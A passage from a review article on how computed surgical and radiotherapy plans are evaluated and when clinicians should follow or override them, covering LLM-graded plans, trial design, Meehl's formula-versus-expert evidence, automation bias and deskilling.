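The same difficulty arises earlier in surgery to reposition the jaws, when doctors decide who needs an operation. Campuzano-Donoso, Fonseca-Lascano and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies in Orthognathic and Reconstructive Maxillofacial Surgery*, review a program that used photographs of faces to classify people as needing surgery or not, and was correct for 366 of 410. They point out that a "surgery" label in such data often records what doctors decided in the past. A program trained at a clinic that operates readily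 may learn to recommend surgery readily, and it would still appear accurate when tested against that clinic's records.

Agreement on a summary measurement can also hide errors in its parts. The review describes a comparison of four commercial programs with measurements from 50 CT scans. The programs' figures for the angle between the upper and lower jaws did not differ significantly from the CT figures. But that angle is the difference between two others, which locate each jaw relative to the skull, and the programs' figures for both of those did differ. The errors must have largely cancelled out in the subtraction, but a surgeon deciding which jaw to move needs both angles to be right.

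Expert agreement is more convincing when the task has a correct answer. For example, several examiners can mark the same point on a skull, and researchers can measure how far the program's mark is from theirs. An operation may have several good plans, and Campuzano-Donoso and colleagues accordingly find much more testing of programs that locate landmarks than of programs that plan operations.

### Operative steps written by language models

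Language models can write out an operation as a list of steps, and researchers have mostly judged these lists by asking for opinions. *SURGENT* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model act as different hospital departments and plan a patient's care together. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, compared the system's surgical plans with reference answers and gave them an average feasibility score of 9.33, compared with 6.32 to 8.86 for other systems. Five human experts also gave the system high marks, but for how realistic its reasoning and teamwork were. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

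Using a language model as the grader adds its own bias. İyigün, Dünki and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, compared language models with an international expert panel and found that the models systematically leaned towards approval. A lenient grader may still rank systems correctly if it is equally lenient with all of them. That means Shi and colleagues may well have the best of the systems they compared, but its score of 9.33 is weak evidence that its plans are safe.

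Surgeons are better placed to notice a dangerous step, but averaging their grades can hide it. In *ChatGPT delivers mostly satisfactory but occasionally inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers*, eight specialists graded GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about keyhole hip surgery. They rated 11 excellent or needing only minimal clarification. The only answer rated unsatisfactory was about positioning the patient, but one about preventing blood clots raised safety concerns even though it was rated satisfactory.

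*LL-MAROCO*, a study of a robot for cutting the jawbone, describes a similar lapse. ChatGPT-4 wrote the steps for an operation that frees the upper jaw so the surgeon can move it. Its answers got worse when the researchers described the procedure more fully, and it once treated a broad, irregular ridge of bone as a specific cutting path.

Surgeons also disagree with each other, which limits what any agreement score can show. *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy* compares a language model's recommended operations with those of two surgeons for eight children. The surgeons agreed with the model 83.9% and 73.4% of the time, and with each other 79.2% of the time. If two surgeons differ on a fifth of decisions, no program can average more than about 90% agreement with them. The model's agreement with the surgeons was much lower for operations involving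 one shin muscle, at only 31% and 25%.

Graders may be responding partly to how expert an answer sounds. In *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models*, a blinded study of advice on perforated stomach ulcers, answers with more information and more technical vocabulary scored higher for reliability. Those answers may have been better, but graders influenced by length and fluency could also score a wrong answer too highly.

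Checking the steps against explicit rules avoids some of these problems. For *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (2026), Li, Yuan and colleagues worked with two experienced surgeons to write rules for each phase of a gastric bypass, an operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the bowel. For instance, to test a new join for leaks, the surgeon must clamp the bowel before injecting dye, or the dye will run downstream. The researchers made 191 sequences of steps that obeyed the rules and 199 that broke them, and tried several ways of telling the two apart.

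| Method of judging | Valid sequences accepted | Sequences with steps in the wrong order rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance from a standard sequence | 18.8% | 87.3% |
| Share of steps in the same relative order | 93.2% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 80.3% |

Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, rejected most valid alternatives. A more lenient cut-off would have accepted more of them but also let through more errors. Most of the language models flagged steps that didn't belong but missed steps in the wrong order. ChatGPT approved a leak test that placed the dye before the clamp because all the necessary steps were there. The models were not given the full rules, and newer ones may do better.

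Li and colleagues also had open video-reading models, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, write the steps themselves. The models received a video clip, the name of the current phase, the steps already completed and a list of possible steps. The best model completed the phase without breaking a rule 31% of the time. When the researchers also supplied the current step and a list of which steps belong to each phase, the best score rose to 73%. The researchers acknowledge that passing such rules shows only that a plan meets a minimum standard of safety. Someone also has to write new rules for every operation.

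Blinding graders and having them assess disagreements more closely can also make opinion-based grading fairer. *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes a study that mixed plans from two language models with oncologists' own plans for the same 79 patients. Five oncologists graded all 237 plans without knowing who or what had written them, so any leniency would apply to the human plans too. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), a study of breast cancer planning, includes a form for grading every proposal that differs from the expert team's. The grader must decide whether the proposal is a real treatment and whether it could still suit the patient. This separates reasonable alternatives from mistakes, which a simple agreement percentage cannot do.

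### When the picture does the work

Many planning systems give the operator both a recommendation and a better view of the anatomy. A trial in prostate surgery suggests that the better view alone might matter a great deal.

*Trifecta Outcomes After Use of 3-Dimensional Digital Models for Planning* (2024) reports on 92 men who had robotic surgery to remove the prostate at six American teaching hospitals. Surgeons planned 51 of the operations from the usual MRI scan and biopsy results. For the other 41, they also had a 3D model of the patient's anatomy. The model did not suggest where to cut, but surgeons could rotate it on a phone and see it in a corner of the robot's screen.

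| Outcome 18 months after surgery | With 3D model | Usual planning | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer recurrence, judged by a blood test (PSA) | 0 | 7 (17.9%) | 0.01 |
| Radiotherapy after surgery | 1 (3.1%) | 12 (31.6%) | 0.002 |
| Average sexual function score (higher is better) | 16.8 | 9.8 | 0.002 |
| Full bladder control | 22 (78.6%) | 29 (80.6%) | 0.84 |
| **All three goals met** | 12 (48.0%) | 3 (10.0%) | 0.002 |

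The three goals were no sign of cancer without further treatment, sexual function no worse than before, and full bladder control. The difference was 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14 to 62). A model could plausibly help by showing how close the tumour lies to the nerves that control erections, so the surgeon knows which nerves are safe to spare.

These benefits are remarkably large for a picture, and there are good reasons to doubt their size. The report is a secondary analysis that the researchers planned in advance, but the trial's primary measure was the PSA test, and the combined result is one of several other outcomes they examined. They did not adjust for differences between the groups, which can easily arise by chance among 92 people. The surgeons also knew which patients had a model, which could have influenced decisions about radiotherapy.

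Missing patients are a bigger problem. The percentages imply that the combined result covers only 25 of the 41 men with a model and 30 of the 51 without. If the 16 missing men with a model did as badly as the usual-planning group, and the 21 missing men without one did as well as the model group, the success rates would be about 33% with a model and 26% without. That assumption is pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing men.

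Even a much smaller benefit would complicate other trials. If a 3D model helps surgeons even without advice, a trial that compares a model plus advice with flat scans can't show whether the advice helped. This applies to the studies that compared AI hip planning with flat X-rays, and to InEurHeart, in which operators received a 3D view of the scar along with the targets. Barone and colleagues make the general point that comparing two complete ways of working can't show which component produced the difference. That may not matter to a hospital buying the whole package, but a developer who wants to improve the package needs to know which components help.

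### Endpoints and comparators

Researchers use surrogate endpoints because they can study them in fewer patients. If 2% of patients had a stroke each year after appendage closure, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take almost 11,000 patients in each group. A leak on a scan is common enough to study in a few hundred. A surrogate is worth using if there is evidence that changing it changes what happens to patients. Refraction after cataract surgery meets that standard, but knee alignment so far has not, at least for small improvements in alignment and within the first year.

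A weak comparator can make a system look useful when a simple alternative would do as well, such as an old lens formula with a correction for long eyes or a three-item checklist for stomas. Campuzano-Donoso and colleagues describe a study of 705 jaw surgery patients in which researchers compared a neural network with an older statistical method for predicting the position of 32 points on the face after surgery. The older method was more accurate for 16 points and the network for six, with no significant difference for the other ten. If the researchers had compared the network only with guesswork, it would have looked like a clear success.

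### New scanners, new implants and new software

A trial tests a system with particular scanners, implants and software, all of which can change within a few years. The jaw surgery review contrasts two ways of testing a program that finds landmarks. In one study, researchers pooled scans from two hospitals and three machines, then set some aside for testing. In the other, the only external validation of the two, researchers tested the finished program on 470 scans from outside sources, and the average error stayed below 1.3 mm.

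A program that learned from past results has none for an implant that came out last month, but a simulation can run as soon as someone enters the implant's shape and stiffness. The simulation's predictions still need checking against scans of patients who received the implant. Every patient in PREDICT-LAA was due to receive an Amulet, so the trial's result may not hold for other designs.

Software can change after its trial without anyone noticing. The developer of the PEARL-DGS lens formula, for example, corrected an error without changing the version number. A sensible safeguard would be to keep the trial's scans and run them through every new version. If an update changed the proposed implant for 10 of 500 patients, surgeons could review those plans, but if it changed 200, the old trial would be poor evidence for the new software.

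Retraining a model on recent patients can also introduce errors. When surgeons give stomas to the patients a model flags, fewer of those patients have leaks. A new version trained on these results may underestimate the risk for similar patients and stop flagging them. This would be the same mistake as in the invented example, except that the hidden protection would come from the model's own advice.

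### Why adherence has to be recorded

Suppose complications occur in 10% of patients with ordinary planning, and following the computed plan would reduce this to 6%. If operators follow the plan for a random half of the patients assigned to it, the complication rate in that group will be 8%. A plan that everyone follows but that only reduces complications to 8% will give the same result. Developers need a record of whether operators followed the plan to tell whether they should find out why operators reject good plans or make better ones.

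Trials should keep patients in their assigned groups for the main analysis and also report adherence. Barone and colleagues describe PEACH, a randomised trial of a language model that helps doctors with paperwork before surgery. In 26 of 272 consultations, doctors were supposed to have the tool but didn't use it, and the analysis counted these consultations with the group that had no tool. Doctors may have skipped it for unusually simple or urgent patients, in which case the two groups were no longer alike.

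### A trial to separate picture, recommendation and execution

A trial could randomise patients at three points to separate the effects of the 3D model, the software's recommendation and how exactly the surgeon carries out the plan. In knee replacement, for example, every patient would have the same type of CT scan. The software would make a 3D model and a plan for each patient and save both before anybody saw them. The surgeon would write a first plan from the ordinary scan.

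| What the comparison tests | Who is randomised | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Everyone | Surgeon sees the 3D model and revises the plan | Surgeon looks at the ordinary scan again and revises the plan |
| Recommendation | Patients whose surgeon saw the model but still disagrees with the computed plan | Surgeon sees the computed plan and makes a final decision | Surgeon reconsiders without it |
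| Execution | Everyone | Robot | Ordinary instruments |

In the first two comparisons, both groups reconsider their plans, because reconsidering may improve a plan even without help. Barone and colleagues recommend this design for trials of language models. In PRECISE LAAO, teams changed a third of their choices after seeing a simulation, but no group reconsidered its choices without one.

Restricting the second comparison to disagreements greatly reduces the number of patients it needs. Suppose 10% of patients have a poor result, the surgeon and the software disagree about 30% of patients, and seeing the computed plan would reduce poor results in that 30% to 6%. Detecting that reduction would take about 720 patients in each group, or 1,440 in total. If the comparison also included patients for whom the two plans matched, the difference would shrink to 1.2 percentage points, and detecting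 it would take about 9,300 patients in each group. Finding 1,440 disagreements would still take about 4,800 patients whose surgeons saw the 3D model. If the trial assigned half of its patients to the model, it would need about 9,600 patients overall.

The researchers would have to decide in advance how big a difference counts as a disagreement, or trivial ones would fill the trial. They would also record the software version, the surgeon's plan at each stage and the reason for any departure. A CT scan after surgery would show how closely the implant matched the final plan. Experts could assess the rest of the operation by grading videos of it, as they did for a British trial of surgery for cancer of the gullet. *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions* reports that surgeons in that trial supplied 62 usable videos, which assessors scored on criteria such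 as tissue handling and technical safety.

The main outcome should be patients' own reports of how their knee feels, collected by people who don't know which group each patient is in. A panel could also judge whether each change of plan was an improvement, using only what the surgeon could have known at the time and accepting that several plans may be reasonable. Counting harmful changes separately matters, because a system that improves ten plans and ruins five could look good on average.

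When a trial randomises patients, surgeons may learn from the recommendations and start planning their other patients the same way, which would make the groups more alike. Randomising surgeons instead avoids this but needs a larger trial, since one surgeon's patients tend to have similar results. With 30 patients per surgeon and a correlation of 0.02 between their results, the trial would need 1 + 29 × 0.02 = 1.58 times as many patients.

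Hiding a computed plan also raises an ethical problem if that plan reveals a serious error in the surgeon's plan. Before the operation, an independent surgeon could review every case where the two plans differ greatly and step in if the patient would be in danger. The trial would have to report how often this happened, because stepping in would remove from the comparison the patients whom the recommendation might have helped most.

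## When an operator should follow the plan and when to depart from it

Without trials like that, an operator who disagrees with a computed plan has little direct evidence on whether that plan or their own is better. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts of each case, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them in the same way every time. The formulas were usually at least as accurate as the experts. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface Meehl added in 1996, by which time there were 136 comparisons from many fields and no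 more than 5% had favoured the expert. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) concludes that Meehl's view had "stood up extremely well".

One advantage of formulas is that they always give the same answer from the same facts, whereas experts differ from one another and from one day to the next. In *Parallel/Opposed*, a published debate on automated radiotherapy planning, Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026) cite a study in which seven planners of varying experience each planned treatment for the same 15 patients. The spread in plan quality fell by about half when the planners had help from software trained on past plans.

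There is some similar evidence on surgeons. In 2023 El Moheb and colleagues compared a machine-learning risk calculator with surgeons' own estimates of complications after emergency operations. The calculator was more accurate overall, and surgeons who saw its estimates predicted better than those who didn't. *The Role of Perioperative Artificial Intelligence in Colon and Rectal Surgery*, by Chen, Feroz and Holubar, lists that study but also one from 2019, in which a widely used American calculator predicted the complication rate for a group of bowel surgery patients but not the risk for individuals.

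Meehl's evidence applies best to software that estimates an outcome from recorded facts and learned from past patients' outcomes, such as a lens formula or the Wuhan stoma model. A surgeon who merely feels that a 21 D lens would suit an eye better than the calculated 20 D has no good reason to trust that feeling. The evidence applies poorly to a knee planner trained to copy surgeons and offers little guidance on physics simulations, because neither learns from patients' outcomes.

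### The broken leg

Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for a broken leg, which outweighs everything the formula includes.

Operators often come across facts like this. A surgeon may see that the bowel has a poor blood supply, or find that a hip cup won't grip. A cardiologist may feel an implant come loose at a gentle tug. The experts in Meehl's comparisons usually made one prediction, whereas an operator keeps learning about the patient after the software has produced its plan. The case for departing from a plan is therefore stronger in surgery than in Meehl's studies, and it gets stronger as the operation goes on.

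But people tend to see exceptions where there are none. In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians saw a formula's answer and could change it. Their changes were wrong more often than right.

A fact counts as a broken leg only if it is reliable, it is strongly linked to the outcome, and the software didn't already use it. Suppose a surgeon rejects a model's advice and makes a stoma because the patient has had radiotherapy. If radiotherapy is one of the model's inputs, the surgeon has counted it twice. An air leak when the surgeon tests the join meets all three conditions, provided the model made its estimate before the operation.

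### When overriding pays

Whether an operator should be free to override depends on how often the plans are wrong, how well the operator can tell, and what is at stake. Overriding does more good than always following the plan if

p × s × G > (1 − p) × f × L

- p is the share of plans that are worse than the operator's alternative.
- s is the share of those worse plans that the operator catches and overrides.
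- f is the share of good plans that the operator wrongly overrides.
- G is the average gain to the patient from a right override.
- L is the average loss to the patient from a wrong one.

Suppose 5% of plans are worse than the operator's alternative, and the operator overrides 60% of those but also 10% of the good plans. Out of 1,000 plans, the operator rightly overrides 30 of the 50 worse plans and wrongly overrides 95 of the 950 good ones. If a right override helps as much as a wrong one harms, the overrides do about three times as much harm as good.

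If a correct override gains ten times as much as a wrong one loses (G = 10L), the left side becomes 0.30 and overriding is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is G = 3.2L. The table compares this operator with one who always follows the plan and one who always uses their own.

| Policy for 1,000 patients | Net benefit if G = L | Net benefit if G = 10L |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the computed plan | 0 | 0 |
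| Override when in doubt | −65 L | +205 L |
| Always use the operator's own plan | −900 L | −450 L |

Even when the stakes are high, ignoring the software altogether is the worst policy in this example, because the operator's own plan is better for only one patient in 20.

G and L vary from one decision to another. If a navigation system's path in a sinus operation seems to lead towards the carotid artery, stopping to check takes a few minutes, while carrying on could cause a stroke. If a surgeon changes a lens power by half a dioptre, the possible harm from being wrong is about as large as the possible benefit from being right. The operator in the example should therefore be quick to stop in the sinus operation but should rarely change the lens.

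With G = L, the operator could also make overriding worthwhile by being more selective. If s stays at 60%, f must fall from 10% to about 3%. In the example, only 30 of the operator's 125 doubts are right, or 24%. If the operator instead acted only on a sign that appears with half of the bad plans and 1% of the good ones, about 25 overrides would be right and 9 or 10 wrong, a success rate of about 72%. Good broken-leg facts are signs of this kind, because they rarely turn up when the plan is sound.

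None of the trials described so far measured s or f. The value of p also depends on who is operating, since a novice's alternative will beat the computed plan less often than an expert's will.

### What happens when people get advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

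When people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice on it.

They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have rejected at least 4 of the AI's 73 correct answers per 100 reviews. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 pictures.

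Few of these experiments resemble surgery. They date from January 2020 to June 2023, many of the participants were not clinicians, and each experiment had to include AI working alone, which is impossible for most operations. The main lesson for operators is that a final human check improves on good software only if the person can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

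Experts can follow bad advice even on tasks they do well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a product in clinical use would have, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

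Software can also mislead operators when it fails to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers without AI but only 39% when they had an AI that failed to mark those cancers. Operators who rely on software to warn them near a critical structure could similarly miss the structure if the warning doesn't sound.

Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped somewhat. In a separate experiment, wrong advice from a supposed human expert was about as harmful, so the problem may be how people take advice in general.

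Studies closer to surgery show that AI can both help clinicians and mislead them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 possible knee ligament injuries. AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias, the tendency to trust the AI too much, caused 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6 errors per 100 assessments.

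Leivaditis and colleagues also describe ten thoracic surgeons who planned lung operations for 140 cases with and without an AI-built 3D model. With the model, they made 35% fewer errors in choosing the operation. In a larger retrospective study, surgeons with such a model carried out the planned operation in 97.3% of patients, while surgeons with only flat CT images did so in 80.0% of similar patients. Most patient outcomes were about the same in both groups.

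Surgeons may rate fluent text too highly. In another study from the same review, surgeons graded language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery scenarios, then saw expert answers and could revise their grades. They changed 7.57% of grades from approval to disapproval and 2.59% from disapproval to approval.

People also reject good advice from algorithms. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. A surgeon who remembers one badly wrong plan may react the same way.

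Doctors may fail to benefit from good advice for other reasons too. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not test why access helped the physicians so little. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

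*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to advice as it becomes harder to verify. This is worrying for surgical planning because an operator has no quick way to check a simulation of blood flow, though they can check an outline against the scan in seconds.

### Radiotherapy: acceptance before and after real treatment

Radiotherapy departments have used machine-made plans for years. A radiotherapy plan sets the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams to give the tumour enough radiation and nearby organs as little as possible. An oncologist, unlike most surgeons, can see the whole predicted result on a screen before treatment starts.

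UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021) describes a study of 100 men with prostate cancer at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. A program trained on the plans of 99 past patients made a plan for each new patient. Oncologists compared it with a human planner's, without knowing which was which. They judged 89% of the machine plans acceptable.

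The oncologists picked the machine plan 83% of the time for men who had already been treated, when the choice was only an exercise, but 61% of the time for men whose treatment would follow the chosen plan. Hospital Healthcare reports that the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.02) and that the researchers could not fully explain it.

The oncologists may have chosen the machine plan less often for real patients because they looked harder when the choice mattered, and noticed faults that they missed in the exercise. The two groups also consisted of different patients, which could explain some of the drop. The plans were unlabelled, so the oncologists could have acted on distrust of the machine only if they recognised its style. They still preferred the machine plan for most of the real patients, so the study is better evidence against relying on simulated choices than against the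 plans.

After the study, the hospital began using machine-made plans for most of its prostate patients. According to UHN, building the software took about six months, and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. The two researchers who developed it receive royalties from a radiotherapy software company.

The same hospital later tested a similar program on brain tumours. In *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*, Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024) gave oncologists one machine plan and usually two human plans for each of 61 patients. The plans were again unlabelled and for real treatment. Machine plans made up 34.5% of the plans offered and 36.1% of those chosen, so the oncologists showed no preference. They judged 93% of the machine plans and 94% of the human plans acceptable. The machine plans took about 46 minutes less to make.

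Evidence from other hospitals is mixed. In *Parallel/Opposed*, Joseph Harms argues for keeping human planners closely involved and cites several studies in which physicians' preference for AI plans fell by a few percentage points between testing and clinical use. His opponent, Carlos Cardenas, cites a blinded study of head and neck cancer in which doctors chose the automatic plan for 29 of 30 real patients. Much of that earlier automation used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

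Personal taste accounts for some rejections. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, two oncologists almost never preferred the AI plans and two others often did. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, one of two oncologists preferred the automatic plan in 62.5% of cases with tumours near the edge of the lung and the other in 37.5%, though both found every automatic plan acceptable. Cardenas cites a study in which three physicians reviewed plans and marked organs that needed better protection. In 83% of cases where an organ was marked, only one of the three had marked it.

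In a Dutch study of breast radiotherapy that both debaters cite, 74% of AI plans met every dose goal, and small manual changes raised this to 86%. Planners also adjusted 35% of the plans that had met every goal from the start. Harms believes these adjustments reflect human judgement, while Cardenas believes such changes add variation without necessarily improving care. Neither cites evidence on whether the patients did better, so the changes could have been improvements or just habit.

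### Does using the software erode skill?

An operator who stops making plans may become worse at judging them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a study that Sánchez describes, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

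That is six fewer patients in every 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study wasn't randomised, and the patients or working conditions may have changed. It also can't show whether a loss would last. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital may therefore still detect more overall despite some loss of skill if the AI is always available, but may not if the system often fails.

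There is little direct evidence on surgeons. Leivaditis and colleagues found little long-term research on loss of skill in heart and lung surgery, and treat it as something to study rather than an established effect. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, an October 2026 article, argues that experienced surgeons are at risk too, because long reliance on recommendations may make them less vigilant. That is plausible, but the colonoscopy study still comes closest to measuring the effect.

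Trainees risk never acquiring the skill themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a trainee who follows continuous prompts may complete an operation without understanding the anatomy or how to deal with a failure. It proposes testing whether the trainee still performs well when the guidance is removed. But software can also help trainees learn. Leivaditis and colleagues report that residents did better on educational tasks after using a program that labels anatomy in videos of lung surgery.

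If operators became worse at planning, fewer computed plans would be worse than the operators' own alternatives, so p would fall. Operators would probably also catch fewer of the bad plans, so s would fall too. Both changes would make the override rule favor following the plan more strongly, even though patients would be less safe than before. A department that uses the rule should therefore test its operators periodically on planning without the software.

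### Sorting overrides by reason

Two operators can make the same change for very different reasons, and the reason affects how much weight the change deserves.

| Reason | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The join in the bowel fails its air test | Change the plan if the software didn't know this |
| Failed execution | A cutting guide won't sit on the bone | Fix the problem, or recalculate the remaining steps |
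| Different view of the patient's interests | The patient would accept a higher leak risk to avoid a bag | Choose by the patient's values |
| Hunch | The implant looks too big, but the surgeon can't say why | Check before changing anything |

New information gives the strongest grounds for an override, for the reasons Meehl gave. The software can also provide it, as when a lens formula flags an eye as unlike its past cases. Leivaditis and colleagues make this kind of check the first of four "gates" that a recommendation should pass before it influences a decision about heart surgery. The team making the decision first asks whether developers validated the model for patients like this one. It then asks whether its members understand the recommendation and its limits, whether the model might be less accurate for some groups of patients, and whether the advice fits the full clinical picture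 and the patient's goals. Leivaditis and colleagues haven't yet tested the scheme in practice.

When execution fails, the plan may still have been right, though a plan that operators often can't carry out is a poor one even if it looks good on the screen. If soft tissue stops a guide from seating, clearing the tissue may be enough. But if the surgeon has already cut 2 mm too much bone, the later cuts in the original plan no longer fit, and following them would make things worse.

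Evidence that formulas predict well doesn't help settle a disagreement about the patient's interests, because that disagreement isn't about prediction. Harms gives the example of a lung cancer patient who also has scarring throughout the lungs. Standard planning goals balance the dose to several organs, but for this patient it may be worth giving other organs more radiation to protect the healthy lung. A program with fixed goals could therefore choose the wrong plan even if it predicted every dose correctly.

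Hunches are the hardest reasons to judge, because some reflect years of experience that the surgeon can't put into words, and others reflect a recent case that went badly. The surgeon can usually test a hunch quickly by looking again at the segmentation, measuring the bone or asking a colleague. A surgeon who finds a mislabelled edge, for example, now has new information rather than just a hunch. If the surgeon finds nothing, they should normally follow a well-tested plan, especially if a later step will show whether it was wrong. Stopping needs less justification than substituting another plan, and a hunch is enough reason to stop when carrying on could do irreversible harm.

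### Checkpoints during the procedure

A plan with several steps includes predictions that the operator can check during the procedure. For each checkpoint, the team should know in advance what it will see if the plan is right, how much difference from that is acceptable, and what it will do if the difference is larger.

Suppose a knee plan predicts an inner gap of 18 mm after the first cuts. The team might continue if the measured gap is within 2 mm of that, and recalculate the remaining cuts if it is 2 to 4 mm off. If it is more than 4 mm off, the surgeon would stop and check whether the robot is still tracking the bones accurately, because recalculating from a wrong position would produce another bad plan.

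The tolerance has to allow for measurement error. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 mm, a limit of 1 mm would raise an alarm in about 32% of knees in which nothing is wrong. A limit of 2 mm would do so in about 5%, but would miss more real problems. As with the override rule, the right limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Checkpoints are most useful just before a step that the operator can't undo. In a jaw reconstruction, the surgeon checks that the tumour's edge is where the scan showed it before cutting the fibula to length. If the surgeon has to remove more jaw than planned, a gap meant for one piece of bone may need two. In an ablation, the cardiologist can record the signals at a target before burning it. Healthy signals where the plan showed a scar suggest that the scan or its alignment is wrong, so the other targets may be wrong too.

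Stanford University's radiotherapy department has built a checkpoint into its planning software for head and neck cancer (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*). The software prepares the beams and dose goals in under five minutes, then stops so that a planner can review and correct them before starting the main calculation, which takes 50 to 60 minutes on an ordinary workstation. Users found the pause most valuable for patients with unusual anatomy.

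Kovalchuk and colleagues compared 500 patients treated with these plans with 500 treated earlier with manual ones. The average maximum dose to the brainstem was 3.6 Gy lower with the automated plans, and the tumours still received the prescribed dose. Other changes in care over those six years could have contributed to the lower dose, and the comparison can't show how much the pause helped.

Some checkpoints should lead the team to stop the procedure. Before closing a left atrial appendage, the team could agree to stop after a certain number of failed attempts to position the device. That number is easier to choose beforehand than after an hour of work, when one more attempt tends to seem reasonable.

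Some long procedures will depart from the plan. If each of six steps has a 95% chance of going as planned, independently of the others, all six will go as planned in only 74% of patients (0.95⁶). About a quarter of patients will therefore need at least one change, even though only 5% of steps will change. The Galway stent trial will count the share of steps changed.

### Committing to a plan before seeing the computer's

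An operator can protect their judgement by writing down their own plan before opening the software's. The teams in PRECISE LAAO did this when they recorded an implant size before seeing the simulation. It needn't take long. For a hip replacement, the surgeon might note the cup size, the stem size and anything about the patient that worries them.

The surgeon can compare the computed plan with the note, which is also the only way to tell later whether the surgeon deferred to the plan or already agreed with it. Sánchez also recommends forming a view before consulting the software, but presents the benefit as an untested hypothesis. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, lists prompting and reflection among the ways to reduce bias, but none of the studies it includes tested whether AI helps.

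Committing to a plan before seeing the software's could also backfire. A surgeon who has written down size 52 may defend it against good advice, much as the physicians with GPT-4 may have stuck to their first impressions. One remedy is to require surgeons to give a reason for whichever plan they choose when theirs differs from the software's. For routine cases where the software has a good record, writing their own plan for one patient in ten might be enough for surgeons to keep their planning skill and monitor their agreement with the software.

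### What to record

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often the decision got worse as well as how often it improved. For a procedure, it also helps to record when the operator departed from the plan and what they found.

A log that contains only overrides is misleading. In the earlier example, it would include the 125 plans in 1,000 that the operator overrode but omit the 20 bad plans that the operator followed, which may have harmed patients most. Reviewers therefore also need a sample of the plans that operators accepted, including some from patients who did well.

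Results alone can't show which overrides were right, but independent reviewers could compare the two plans without knowing which one the surgeon used or how the patient fared. Their verdicts would give rough estimates of p, s and f, although the reviewers would share any mistaken beliefs common in the specialty.

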